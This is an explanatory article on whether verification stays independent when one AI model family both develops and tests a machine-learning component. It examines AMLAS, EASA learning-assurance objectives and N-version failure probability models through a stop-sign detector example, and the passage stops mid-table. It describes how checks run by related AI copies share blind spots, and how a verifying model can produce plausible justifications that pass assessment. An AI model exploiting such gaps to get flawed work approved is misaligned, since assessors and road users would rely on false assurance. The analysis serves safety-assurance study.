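# Independence of verification when one AI model family builds and tests a machine-learning component

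## Independent verification and what automated development changes

Independent verification means that someone other than a product's maker does the final check. Safety engineers also apply it to machine-learning components. A machine-learning component is a trained model, with the software around it, that does one job inside a larger system, such as finding stop signs in the video from a car's camera. In most projects so far, people have gathered the data for such a component, trained it and tested it. AI models can now do much of that work. If one model both builds and tests a component, or two closely related models share the work, the builder and the tester may make mistakes on the same cases. Engineers use "independent" in several senses, and whether the check still counts as independent depends on which one they mean.

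### How a component learns and how engineers check it

These components mostly come from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as n pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). Each x is an input, such as a frame of high-definition video for a detector, which comes to more than six million numbers. Each y is a label, the right answer for that input. The method assumes that an unknown function f gives the right answer for every possible input, and training searches for a function h that comes close to f. Because nobody writes down what a stop sign looks like, the examples serve as the specification, and any mistake that runs through them becomes part of it.

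A model can do well on its training examples but badly on other data, so engineers hold some data back. Paterson and colleagues use three sets. Development data trains and tunes the model. Internal test data helps the developers choose among candidate models. Verification data is withheld until the developers think the model is fit for release, and is then used to check that the finished component meets its stated requirements.

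Every test also needs a test oracle, which determines the correct output for a test case. For a detector, the oracle is usually a label (a box around the sign, plus the word "stop") and a rule for how closely the detector's box must match the label's. An oracle can be wrong. For example, if the label omits a sign that is in the image, a detector that misses the sign passes the test.

A separate checker is useful because someone who misread a requirement while building a component will probably misread it again while writing the tests. Aviation regulators from Brazil, the European Union, the United States and Canada describe a similar mechanism in the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*. A development error can remain in a certified design until a particular input, environment or crew action exposes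 it. The developers probably did not anticipate those conditions, so they neither designed nor tested for them. A second person may have different gaps in knowledge and test for conditions the developers missed.

### AMLAS and learning assurance

Two bodies of guidance apply this idea to machine learning. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York set out a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. The method has six stages, from defining the component's safety role to deploying it. AMLAS has no legal force and is offered "as guidance only", but Paterson and colleagues report that it has supported guidance for British defence, the English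 health service and the car industry. AMLAS is intended for conventional components, such as image classifiers, rather than large language models, but a stop-sign detector built by a language model is still a conventional component.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in the EU. Its term "learning assurance" covers the planned steps a developer takes to show, with enough confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in a learning process and that the result performs as required on new data. EASA's concept paper of March 2024, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, sets out the objectives and calls verification data the "test data set". *CoDANN II* (2021), which EASA wrote with Daedalean, a company that develops machine learning for aircraft, contains an earlier diagram of the process with a step named "Independent data and learning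 verification".

The concept paper is not law either, and EASA states in it that the guidance is not yet definitive. But EASA reported in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements it sets for a particular design. EASA published a first proposal for binding rules in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet responded to them in September.

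The meaning of "independent" already affects anyone who builds with AI tools. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that an AI tool may not need qualification (a formal demonstration that the tool is trustworthy) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If the AI model that writes the code, data, labels or test cases also verifies them, the developer would have to explain why that exemption applies.

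### Five things "independent" can mean

EASA gives three definitions of independence in its glossary, one for aircraft functions, one for the people doing assurance and one for data sets. For a component and its checker it helps to separate five:

- Separate data: no image or other data point appears in both the development data and the verification data.
- Hidden data: the developers cannot see the verification data, or results on it, until they have finished. Otherwise they may tune the component to the test, perhaps without meaning to.
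- Separate people: a different person, team or company does the checking.
- Separate methods: the check uses a different technique, for example a mathematical proof in place of more test images.
- Separate causes of error: whatever makes the builder go wrong on a case does not also make the checker go wrong on it.

A shared blind spot is a kind of case that the developing side gets wrong and that the verifying side, for the same reason, fails to test or judges wrongly. The kind of independence that matters here is having separate causes of error. Separate data and hidden data guard instead against a component that has memorised its examples or that its developers have fitted to the test. The test data can be fully separate and hidden even if neither it nor the training data includes any snow-covered signs.

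Statistically independent data sets can still have the same gaps. EASA's definition of independence for data sets requires that they share no data and have "a certain level of statistical independence". Two batches of images drawn at random from one source meet that standard, since neither draw affects the other. But both follow the same distribution, so a case that the source never produces will be missing from both, and a larger test set from that source won't include it either. A good score shows that the component works on the kind of images the source produces, and its performance on the road depends on how well those images match road conditions.

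In human projects, errors usually had separate causes partly because different people did the work. Two engineers have driven on different roads and learned from different teachers, and they make slips on different days. A verifier who grew up somewhere with hard winters may ask about snow without anyone having planned for it. The project that Paterson and colleagues sketch has much of this variety. Domain experts set the ranges of weather and light. Trained staff draw the bounding boxes, and a random sample of their work is checked again. The photographs come from Germany although the car will drive in Britain, and the test designers draw on what has troubled human drivers and earlier automated vehicles.

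Separate teams were only ever partly independent. Both teams read the same requirements document, and if it omits snow, both may omit it too. According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club paper *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, giving duplicate programs different data or different designs also typically provides only limited independence.

A model family is a group of AI models from one developer that share a base model, training data or training methods. If one model family replaces all these people, an engineer can ask it for 50,000 labelled images, then ask for another 10,000 in a fresh session, check for duplicates, and store the second batch where the training process cannot read it. These steps keep the second batch separate and hidden, possibly more strictly than in a human office, where colleagues talk informally, but they do not provide separate causes of error.

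The idea of separate people is hard to apply to copies of an AI model. A company can run one copy as "developer" and another as "verifier", each with its own instructions, and its organisation chart will look much as it did before. But if the two copies have the same learned parameters, they start with the same tendencies. Even when a company hires an unrelated company to check its work, their models could miss the same signs of a fault if both companies use the same model family. Different instructions and random sampling do make two copies behave somewhat differently, but experiments are needed to find out how far that difference extends to the cases that matter.

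### The stop-sign detector

The York detector has three safety requirements. It must find any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Fewer than 1% of frames may contain a report of a sign that does not exist. The detector must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Paterson and colleagues turn these requirements into a minimum of 0.90 on a single score, mean average precision, which combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit.

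The detector has to keep that score across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, damage to the sign, and how much of the sign is hidden. That makes 4³ × 3³, or 1,728 combinations, and the authors want samples of every viable one. They add synthetic images of heavy rain where they find too few.

The list omits snow. This is a minor fault in a worked example, and the list must also be justified as sufficient for the intended environment. Snow might be covered by the entry for signs that are 10% or 50% hidden, but leaves or a parked lorry would also satisfy that entry, and the list would not show which of them had hidden the signs.

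Suppose, then, that one model family does the whole job. It writes the description of the operational design domain (the stated range of conditions in which the component must work), generates and labels the images, trains the detector and writes the tests. Suppose also that it has one misconception: when snow hides most of the lettering, it does not treat the sign as a stop sign. "Misconception" is only shorthand for a steady pattern in the model's outputs. A careful human driver would see the red octagon and stop. The misconception could enter at any of these places:

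| Place | Effect on the detector | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Domain description | The list of conditions omits snow-covered signs, so the training data does too | The tests cover the same list, and the coverage report shows no gap |
| Requirements | "Any stop sign" becomes "any legible stop sign" | The pass mark applies only to legible signs |
| Image generation | Winter scenes have snow on the road and clean signs | Fresh images from the same generator have clean signs too |
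| Labelling | Snow-covered signs get no box, and the detector learns to ignore them | The missing box is the oracle, so ignoring the sign counts as correct |
| Data cleaning | A filter throws out snow-covered signs as unusable | The same filter runs on the verification data |
| Training choices | Artificial variations of the images include blur and fog but no snow | Stress tests reuse the same variations |
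| Choice of hard cases | Internal tests favour models that cope with fog and glare | The "difficult" verification cases are also fog and glare |
| Scoring code | The training code skips signs that are mostly covered | The test code skips them as well |
| Reading of results | The developing copy puts a reported miss down to a bad label | The verifying copy accepts the explanation |
| Monitoring after release | The domain description defines which conditions are normal | A monitor built on that description does not flag the missed signs |

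For example, suppose 10,000 frames from real winter driving each contain a stop sign within 80 metres, and snow covers the sign in 600 of them. The detector finds the sign in 9,300 of the 9,400 clear frames and in none of the snowy ones. Its true detection rate is 93%, which fails the 95% requirement. If the verification data has no snow-covered signs but otherwise matches the road, the measured rate is 9,300 out of 9,400, or 98.9%, which passes. The measured rate is also 98.9% if the data includes the snowy frames but lacks the boxes marking their signs, because the oracle treats those frames as having no sign to detect. It then also counts the detector's 600 blank outputs as correct under the false-alarm requirement.

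Wrong labels are a worse problem than missing images because they are harder to detect. Someone outside the project could compare the data set with weather records and notice that it has no snow-covered signs. Wrong labels don't leave a gap in coverage, so someone has to open the images and judge whether the boxes are correct.

Several of these routes also exist in human projects, where an incomplete domain description affects both the training data and the tests. But a human project has other people at the later steps in the table who might catch the omission. For example, York's labelling rule requires a box around the entire sign, however much of it is hidden. A labeller who knows what a snow-covered stop sign looks like would draw that box even if the domain description left out snow. When one model family fills every role, the later steps tend to repeat the first mistake.

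Changing the verification method does not automatically make verification independent. Paterson and colleagues supplement their tests with a formal proof that fog below a certain density will not make the detector misclassify any image in the verification set. The proof is a real guarantee, but only for those images and that mathematical model of fog. If the generating model supplied both and left out snow-covered signs, the proof does not cover those signs either.

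A checker from the same model family can still catch many errors. A detector that has memorised its training images will do badly on new ones, whoever made them, and a programming error that shifts every box ten pixels to the left will show up against correct labels. Separate data and hidden data were designed to expose faults like memorisation, and they do so as well as before.

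## What the AMLAS and EASA texts require

AMLAS and EASA's learning assurance call for independence at several points, in varying words. Some clauses concern data files, others people, and a few require a comparison with the real world. The exact wording matters because a developer that uses one model family for everything can easily meet the clauses about files.

The clauses also differ in how binding they are. In AMLAS, only sentences with the word "shall" are requirements, and the notes and examples clarify them. EASA's concept paper sets numbered objectives and, under many of them, lists "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods an applicant (the company seeking approval) could use to meet the objective.

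### Independence in AMLAS

AMLAS first separates development from verification during data collection, where Activity 7 requires separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification. Hawkins and colleagues write that collecting verification data takes "a different mindset", because the aim is to find realistic ways the model may fail. They also want information about the verification data hidden from the developers, so that nobody tunes the model to individual images.

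The sentences about mindset and hiding do not contain "shall". Hawkins and colleagues call hiding the data "imperative", so they clearly intend it as a requirement, but a developer who applied their rule strictly could treat the different mindset as advice. The different mindset would also be hard to audit. A model instructed to make the detector fail will produce different images from one instructed to make training data, but AMLAS has no test for whether the difference is large enough.

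Activity 13, which covers verification, has a firmer rule that all verification activities "shall be sufficiently independent from the development activities". The developer must also log the steps taken to keep verification data away from the development team. AMLAS sets no threshold for "sufficiently", but Note 31 advises that independence should be proportionate to how critical the model is. A developer can increase independence by using data from more than one source (the example is hospitals) or by separating the engineers into different teams or organisations.

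A second source of data is probably the most effective protection against a shared blind spot. A second hospital has different scanners, staff and patients, so its data varies in ways that a second batch from the same image generator does not.

Claim G5.2 in the safety case is that verification was independent of development, and the log is the evidence for it. The log can include when the model made the second batch, who could open the files and which copy ran the tests, but it need not include anything about whether the two copies would mislabel the same sign.

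The "sufficiently independent" rule also comes late in the process. It does not cover the developer's earlier work of writing the safety requirements, deciding what data it needs and judging that the data is good enough. Other clauses partly make up for this. In Activity 8, the developer "shall consider the gap" between its samples and the real environment. For the accuracy of the data, Hawkins and colleagues suggest studying how people collected it, having experts check a sample, and using diverse sources "to avoid systematic errors". The last suggestion is close to a request for separate causes of error, but the developer can choose a different combination of evidence.

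Expert labels can contain shared errors too. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which three retinal specialists labelled the same data. When the researchers replaced the specialists' majority vote with labels the three had settled by adjudication, the same model made 30% fewer errors.

### Generated scenes in AMLAS

AMLAS permits generated data. Its Note 18 covers simulators, which developers often use when they cannot gather real samples. The developer should record the simulator's settings, and the simulator "might need" its own assurance or approval process, perhaps one similar to the qualification of aircraft software tools. The note seems to apply to an image-generating model too, since the model does the same job here, but "might" leaves open whether a separate process is required.

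Example 39 gives generated scenes as one example of verification evidence. It describes DeepRoad, which uses a generative adversarial network to produce varied driving scenes and find inconsistencies in a driving system. This kind of network pairs an image generator with a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The developer should report the scenarios, the results and the correct labels. The example does not cover a generator that also built the driving system, which would have been an unusual case to raise in 2021.

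The 2025 journal version strengthens the advice on test data. Paterson and colleagues write that developers should gather verification data with an "adversarial mindset". The data need not be balanced or complete, and it should contain more than the usual share of difficult but realistic cases. They also add claim G5.9, that the test data is sufficient to verify the intent of the safety requirement in the operating context. Because the claim refers to intent, if a model has narrowed "any stop sign" to "any legible stop sign" without reporting the change, its test data may suit the narrower requirement perfectly and still fail G5.9.

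However, Paterson and colleagues justify independent verification as a way to avoid data leakage (developers learning about the test), and hiding the test files is enough to prevent that.

### EASA's objectives for data

EASA's training and validation sets together correspond to development data in AMLAS. Under objective DA-04, EASA asks the applicant to write down what it needs from its data, including how it will trace the data's origin and label the data, and how independent the training, validation and test sets must be. Under DM-06, the applicant then divides the data into those sets.

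Two notes to DA-04 give the developer some flexibility. For a component of low criticality, EASA might accept some overlap between the test set and the other data sets. When data comes from outside the company, the applicant may treat a later stage of the pipeline as the data's origin, provided it explains how the source was managed up to that point. A developer could argue that a bought-in image generator is an outside source and start its records with the generator's output. An assessor would then learn little about which photographs the generator was trained on, or whether any showed a sign under snow.

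DM-07 requires the applicant to verify the data throughout, and EASA gives five anticipated means of compliance. Four of them matter most here:

- Completeness (DM-07-1): the data should cover the requirements and the defined operational design domain. One method divides the domain into cells, such as "heavy rain, dark, sign 50% hidden", and counts the images in each.
- Representativeness (DM-07-2): the data should be a sample from the input space "according to the right distribution".
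- Accuracy (DM-07-3): the applicant should look for errors and bias, including "errors introduced by collecting data from a single source", and give special attention to checking the labels.
- Independence (DM-07-5): for safety-related applications, the test set should have no data point in common with the training and validation sets. It should "ideally" consist of real data, with synthetic data where appropriate, for example at the edge of an aircraft's flight envelope.

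The fifth is traceability (DM-07-4), which means the applicant should be able to trace every data set back to its source and reproduce each operation on it. For generated images, that presumably means keeping the exact version of the model, its instructions and its random settings. A developer that rents a model over the internet may be unable to do this after the supplier retires that version.

### The exception for surrogate models

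EASA prefers real test data but has identified one exception: the test set for a surrogate model may consist entirely of output from a "high-fidelity model". A surrogate model is a mathematical model that approximates a complex system, such as an aircraft's propulsion, when physical tests are impractical or too expensive.

This exception makes sense for a small network trained to stand in for a slow airflow simulation. The network is meant to reproduce the simulation, so the simulation's output is the right answer to test it against. The same reasoning doesn't cover the stop-sign detector, even if an applicant calls the image generator a high-fidelity model of the road, because the detector has to find real signs. If the generator never puts snow on a sign, a detector can match all of the generator's labels and still miss a snow-covered sign on the road.

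EASA also asks for evidence about the high-fidelity model. The applicant must record the model's accuracy and fidelity (SU-01) and identify and reduce the extra uncertainty that a surrogate brings (SU-02). Engineers could compare an airflow simulation with wind-tunnel measurements. Similarly, they could compare an image generator's output with photographs of roads, and a developer with enough photographs for that could put many of them in the test set.

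### Tools, and checks on the verification

Objective LM-03 requires the applicant to document the "credit" it seeks from the training environment, meaning the hardware and software on which the model learns, and to qualify that environment accordingly. In certification, a developer takes credit for a tool when it relies on the tool's work instead of another check. A generating model that writes the training code, or decides which images to discard, has a strong effect on the detector. It is unclear whether such a model belongs to the "training environment", since EASA's examples of objectives for that environment concern ordinary machine-learning software and hardware.

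Three further objectives require the applicant to check that the verification was adequate. *CoDANN II*, by EASA and Daedalean, describes this step as confirming that the developer used the data correctly and that the data matches the requirements. The step was called "Data verification" in 2020. EASA renamed it "Independent data and learning verification" in 2021, and the corresponding heading in the 2024 concept paper is "Data and learning verification of verification".

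DM-08 covers the data and the operational design domain (ODD). The applicant should reassess the ODD and confirm that the test data covers all of it. Under LM-16, which covers the trained model, the applicant confirms that the test procedures and results are correct and that the tests cover every requirement and "all pairs of ODD parameters". IMP-12 repeats most of this for the finished component.

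Coverage under the rule about pairs depends heavily on which features are listed. If every pair of values needs a test, the six features on the York list make 183 pairs, compared with 1,728 combinations of all six. Adding snow on the sign as a seventh feature with three levels (none, partial, full) would bring the total to 246 pairs. A developer who left snow off the list would still report full coverage after testing the original 183.

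### Assurance levels

The independence these objectives need depends on how serious a failure would be. EASA's table gives each objective one of three marks at each of five assurance levels: the applicant should satisfy it with independence, should satisfy it, or may choose whether to satisfy it. EASA defines independence here as a separation of responsibilities that allows objective evaluation. Its example is validation "not performed solely by the developer" of a requirement.

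EASA will at first accept no AI component with parts at level A or B, the aircraft levels for the most serious failures, which leaves levels C and D. DO-178C, the main standard for conventional aircraft software, requires much less independence at level C than at level A. Level A has 71 objectives, of which 30 need independence. Level C has 62, of which five need independence, all of them about quality assurance. Developers of conventional level C software may therefore verify their own work, so a rule that independent verification must be done by a different person would give no protection at that level, even if a model counted as a person.

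EASA's glossary also defines independence, in safety assessment, as "a concept that minimises the likelihood of common mode errors", meaning errors that affect several things in the same way. This definition is much closer to the idea of separate causes of error, but EASA applies it to functions and equipment on the aircraft, such as two instruments that should not fail together. EASA would have to extend the definition to the development process to cover a model that builds a detector and a copy of that model that tests the detector.

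### The status of the rules

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists the agency's plans up to 2027, which include a third issue of the concept paper, formal rules and separate work on trustworthy AI tools. The work on tools seems the natural place to address models that generate components.

EASA's November 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the regulations for each part of aviation.

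EASA expects to complete its means of compliance partly from the work of a joint group of two industry standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE. The group's standard, ED-324/ARP6983, had a target publication date of June 2026. Until the rules and their supporting material are final, applicants can use the 2024 concept paper to prepare for approval.

### Independence in older standards

Under DO-178C, verification is independent when someone other than the item's developer does it. A tool may replace the human checker. Where independence is required, the person who writes tests from the detailed requirements should not be the person who wrote the code from them. A model that writes both would defeat the purpose of this rule. Whether it would violate the wording depends on whether two copies of a model count as one person, which was not a practical question when the standard came out in 2011.

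The companion standard for tools, DO-330, offers a firmer basis for an objection. A developer must qualify a tool if it replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output in the normal way. The strictest category covers tools that could introduce an error into the airborne software, and less strict categories cover tools that could fail to detect one. A generating model that builds and tests a component can do both. The developer would have to define what the model must do in that role and show that it does so, which is far harder for a general-purpose model than for a compiler.

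Standards outside aviation grade independence by organisational distance. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, defines three degrees of independence for functional safety assessors, who may be an independent person, department or organisation. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, uses a scale from I0 to I3 for its main safety reviews. At I1 the reviewer is a different person, at I2 someone outside the team, and at I3 someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. This separation guards against commercial pressure and loyalty to colleagues, but not against mistakes that the builder and reviewer share because they use the same model family.

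### The clauses applied to the stop-sign detector

Suppose one model family builds and tests the stop-sign detector with no real photographs and no outside reviewers. The verifying copy has its own instructions, and the training process cannot read the verification data. The domain description omits snow, and if a snow-covered sign appears in an image anyway, the model draws no box around it. The table applies the wording of each clause to this project.

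| Clause | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS Activity 7: three separate data sets | Met | The model makes three batches and removes duplicates |
| AMLAS Activity 7: developers have no information about verification data | Undecided | The developing copy cannot open the files, but has the same parameters as the copy that made them |
| AMLAS Activity 7: a different mindset | Undecided | The verifying copy has different instructions, and AMLAS has no test for a mindset |
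| AMLAS Note 18: assurance of simulators | Undecided | A simulator only "might need" its own approval |
| AMLAS Activity 8: gap between data and reality | Not met | Nobody has compared the images with the road |
| AMLAS Activity 13 and claim G5.2: sufficiently independent | Undecided | The log shows separate runs and hidden files, and "sufficiently" has no threshold |
| AMLAS Note 31: more independence for critical models | Not met | There is one data source and no separate team |
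| AMLAS claim G5.9 (2025): test data fits the intent | Not met | The requirement covers any stop sign, including those under snow |
| EASA DA-04: requirements for the data | Met | The model writes them down |
| EASA DA-07: experts review the domain description | Not met | No human expert has read it |
| EASA DM-06: three data sets | Met | As for AMLAS |
| EASA DM-07-1: completeness | Met | The data covers the domain as the model described it |
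| EASA DM-07-2: representativeness | Not met | Real roads have snow-covered signs |
| EASA DM-07-3: accuracy | Not met | All the data has one source, and nobody else has checked the labels |
| EASA DM-07-5: no common data point | Met | The model removes duplicates |
| EASA DM-07-5: ideally real data | Not met | Every image is synthetic, though "ideally" leaves room for a justification |
| EASA LM-03: qualified training environment | Undecided | The generating model may or may not be part of that environment |
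| EASA SU-01: fidelity of the reference model | Not met | If the developer claims the surrogate exception, it has no evidence of the generator's fidelity |
| EASA DM-08: appropriate domain and data | Not met | The domain is wrong for winter roads |
| EASA LM-16 and IMP-12: complete verification | Undecided | The tests cover every listed pair, but only the same model family has confirmed that the results are correct |

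The project meets five clauses, all of which it can satisfy with its own files and documents. Some of the failures are visible only to a reader who already knows about the snow. For G5.9, DM-07-2 and DM-08, the verifying copy could write a sincere-looking justification that an assessor would accept. An assessor can more easily spot the lack of real data, the single source and the missing expert review, because this doesn't require knowing which cases the model gets wrong.

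### Two draws from one generator

A developer could defend this project by arguing that the test set is independent because two separate draws from a generator share no data points. Any objection would then have to rest on completeness or representativeness. Those checks compare the data with the domain description, and the data would pass because the same model wrote that description.

The first step is mostly right. Nearly identical images do not count as common data points, so even a generator that often repeats itself could comply once exact copies are removed from its output. Two random draws also meet EASA's condition of statistical independence.

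The second step leaves out accuracy. If the generator produces snow-covered signs in the right numbers but leaves out their boxes, the images are complete and representative, but the test is still wrong. DM-07-3 covers this case because it warns about single sources and calls for verifying the labels. An assessor can also cite the preference for real data in DM-07-5.

The third step is correct for completeness, because EASA defines that check in terms of the domain description, but not for representativeness. In EASA's glossary, a data set is representative when its key characteristics are distributed like "the actual input state space for the intended application", which for the detector is what cameras record on real roads.

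This definition can still fail in practice, depending on how the data is checked. EASA mentions a discriminator, a program that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the right distribution. A discriminator built from road photographs might give the generated images a low probability because none of their signs has snow on it. One built from the generator's own images would accept both batches. EASA also mentions methods that compare the test set with the training set, and two batches from one generator should do very well on those.

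Under DA-07, EASA expects "appropriate subject matter experts" to review the domain description for correctness and completeness, including weather and time of year. DM-08 calls for another check at the end. EASA uses the term "novelty" for data that fits the listed parameters but would fall outside the domain if the developer had described the domain properly with another parameter. A snow-covered sign fits that definition well, and EASA asks developers to pay attention to detecting novelties as they define the domain.

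Experts have little to guide them, though. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method for defining the domain because developers have had no further guidance on it. Paterson and colleagues say that ways of assuring that a domain description is complete are still being researched.

A longer list of conditions would not necessarily help either. EASA gives snow as an example of adverse weather for robustness tests, and the 2021 version of AMLAS has a road-sign example that combines light and heavy snow with signs up to 70% hidden. A model that followed either text could generate a scene of heavy snowfall with a lorry parked in front of a clean sign. That scene would meet the condition "heavy snow, 70% hidden" without testing a sign covered in snow.

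An assessor can therefore rebut the defence using the wording of DM-07-3 or DA-07, but not the rule against common data points. The developer would then need to show that someone checked the labels and that qualified experts reviewed the domain. Neither DM-07-3 nor DA-07 prevents those people from asking the same model family for the answer.

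## Probability models of shared failures

AMLAS sets no threshold for "sufficiently independent", but probability theory can quantify the harm from a shared blind spot. The theory comes from work on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a critical system runs all the versions side by side. One version can compensate for another's failure unless both fail on the same input. In the 1980s, researchers derived a formula for how often that should happen, and it needs only small changes to describe a developer and a tester.

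### Two programs written separately

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, started from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. Of everyone who might have taken on a programming job, a proportion θ(x) would write a program that fails on input x. θ(x) is called the difficulty function. If one programmer in ten would write a detector that misses snow-covered signs, θ(x) is 0.1 for those images.

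Suppose a company picks two of these programmers at random and has them work separately. On a given input x, each program fails with probability θ(x). Neither choice affects the other, so the failures on that input are independent, and both programs fail with probability θ(x)².

In use, though, nobody knows which input will come next. Write Θ for the difficulty of a randomly chosen input. The chance that one program fails is the average difficulty, E[Θ], and the chance that both fail is the average of the squares, E[Θ²]. The variance of Θ is E[Θ²] − E[Θ]² by definition, so:

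P(both fail) = E[Θ²] = E[Θ]² + Var(Θ)

Multiplying the two programs' failure rates gives E[Θ]². The model's probability that both fail is higher by the variance of Θ, which is never negative and is zero only if all the inputs that occur in practice are equally hard. Programs written by people who never spoke to each other will therefore fail together more often than multiplication predicts.

For example, suppose 90% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.001 and 10% have a difficulty of 0.1. Each program has a failure rate of 0.0109, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.00012. The true joint rate is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.0010, about 8.4 times as high. Nearly all joint failures occur on the harder 10% of inputs. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the chance that the other program also fails rises from 1.1% to 9.2%.

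The extra program is still worth having here because it cuts the failure rate by a factor of about eleven. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example where the benefit is much smaller, with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A single program fails with probability 0.0058 and a random pair with probability 0.0037, although multiplying the single-program probabilities predicts 0.0000336. Most of the failures occur on two inputs that most of the programmers get wrong.

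Eckhardt and Lee also studied majority votes. Adding voters helps on inputs that fewer than half of the programmers get wrong, and hurts on inputs that more than half get wrong. This matters for labels because a developer can easily have an AI model label every image many times and keep the most common answer. Voting removes occasional slips, but if the model leaves the box off a snow-covered sign in 60% of attempts, the majority of three attempts will omit it 65% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

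### One AI model in place of two programmers

The result assumes that the programmers are a random sample from a population and that the inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution that matches real use. The formula describes the average over all possible pairs, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two specific programs might have no failures in common, which would not refute the theory, just as two heads in a row would not show that a coin is biased.

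Two sessions of one AI model break the sampling assumption behind θ(x)², because they are a single draw from the population of possible developers, followed by two draws from what that model tends to produce. Suppose that on some input, half of the available AI models always fail and the other half never do. Two models picked independently both fail with probability 0.25, but two sessions of one randomly picked model both fail with probability 0.5, because the second session always repeats the result of the first.

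The formula applies again if we fix the AI model, M, and let θ_M(x) be the chance that one session of M fails on input x. If the sessions share no notes or files, their failures are independent for any given input, and the joint failure rate is the square of the average of θ_M plus its variance. But θ_M probably varies more from input to input than the function for a group of human programmers, since every session starts from the same learned parameters. At the extreme, M would fail every time on 1.09% of inputs and never on the rest. One session would then fail as often as a program in the first example, but two would fail together on 1.09% of inputs instead of 0.10%, so adding the second session would not lower the failure rate.

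How close real AI models come to this extreme has to be measured. Estimating θ(x) takes many separately developed programs, so Littlewood and colleagues thought it could hardly ever be done for a real project, but an AI model can write a hundred programs in an afternoon. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested 48 AI-written versions of one program and found 429 inputs on which at least two failed. About 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently.

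Such a measurement still needs the right inputs and a correct oracle. If M also supplies the labels, an input that M always gets wrong will appear to have zero difficulty.

### Different methods

What if the two teams work in different ways? Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this case. Teams using method A have one difficulty function and teams using method B have another. On a given input both programs fail with probability θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Averaging over inputs gives:

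P(both fail) = E[Θ_A] × E[Θ_B] + Cov(Θ_A, Θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If the methods are identical, the covariance equals the variance, and the result is the Eckhardt–Lee formula.

Take the earlier numbers again, with each method finding a tenth of inputs hard. The joint failure rate depends on how far those two tenths overlap:

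| Inputs that are hard for both methods | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10% (the same tenth) | 0.00100 |
| 5% | 0.00051 |
| 1% | 0.00012 |
| None | 0.00002 |

Chance alone would produce an overlap of 1%, and at that level the programs fail together exactly as often as they would if their failures were independent. With no overlap, they fail together less than a fifth as often.

Assuming a negative covariance would be rash. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify the assumption for a real system. Littlewood and Miller found one negative value, but it came from data on an experiment with planted errors, and calculating it required 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other.

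Littlewood and colleagues found modest reassurance in the formula. They regarded identical difficulty functions as a worst case that would never occur in practice, because two teams always differ in some way. Two sessions of the same AI model with the same instructions do reach that worst case. Giving the sessions different instructions should help, but theory cannot predict how much.

A different AI model should help more if it fails on different inputs. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies the Littlewood–Miller theory to neural networks and lists three conditions under which varied design choices reduce common failures. The choices should be logically unrelated, their failures should have different causes, and none should be better than the others overall. Two language models that learned from many of the same web pages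 may not meet the second condition, even if different companies trained them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that diversity should be defined by whether models fail together, since two models can phrase things differently and still reach the same wrong answer.

Adding a different method may also not help if that method is too unreliable. Suppose a program written with method B has the same 15% chance of failing on each input. Its failures then have zero covariance with those of method A, but a pair with one program from each method fails jointly at a rate of 0.0016, compared with 0.0010 for two programs written with method A.

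### A developer and a tester

Most machine-learning projects have one component and someone checking it, rather than two versions running side by side. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, adapted the theory to this situation by replacing inputs with faults. For each kind of fault a program could have, they multiply the probability that it is present by the probability that it escapes a given check. The sum over all kinds is the expected number of faults that remain.

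Let φ be the chance that the developer makes a fault of a given kind, and ψ the chance that the tester misses it if it is there. Averaged over all kinds of fault:

undetected faults per kind = E[φψ] = E[φ] × E[ψ] + Cov(φ, ψ)

The covariance measures how much the tester's weaknesses coincide with the developer's. A tester can miss a fault by never testing for it or by misjudging the result, and ψ includes both. A tester that fails to write a relevant test 60% of the time, and misjudges the result half the time when it does write one, has a ψ of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8.

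Suppose a tenth of all kinds of fault are hard for some model family. The copy that develops the component makes each hard kind of fault with probability 0.55 and each other kind with probability 0.05. A related tester, from the same family, is excellent at finding faults except those of the hard kinds. An unrelated tester is mediocre at finding faults of every kind.

| | Related tester | Unrelated tester |
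|---|---|---|
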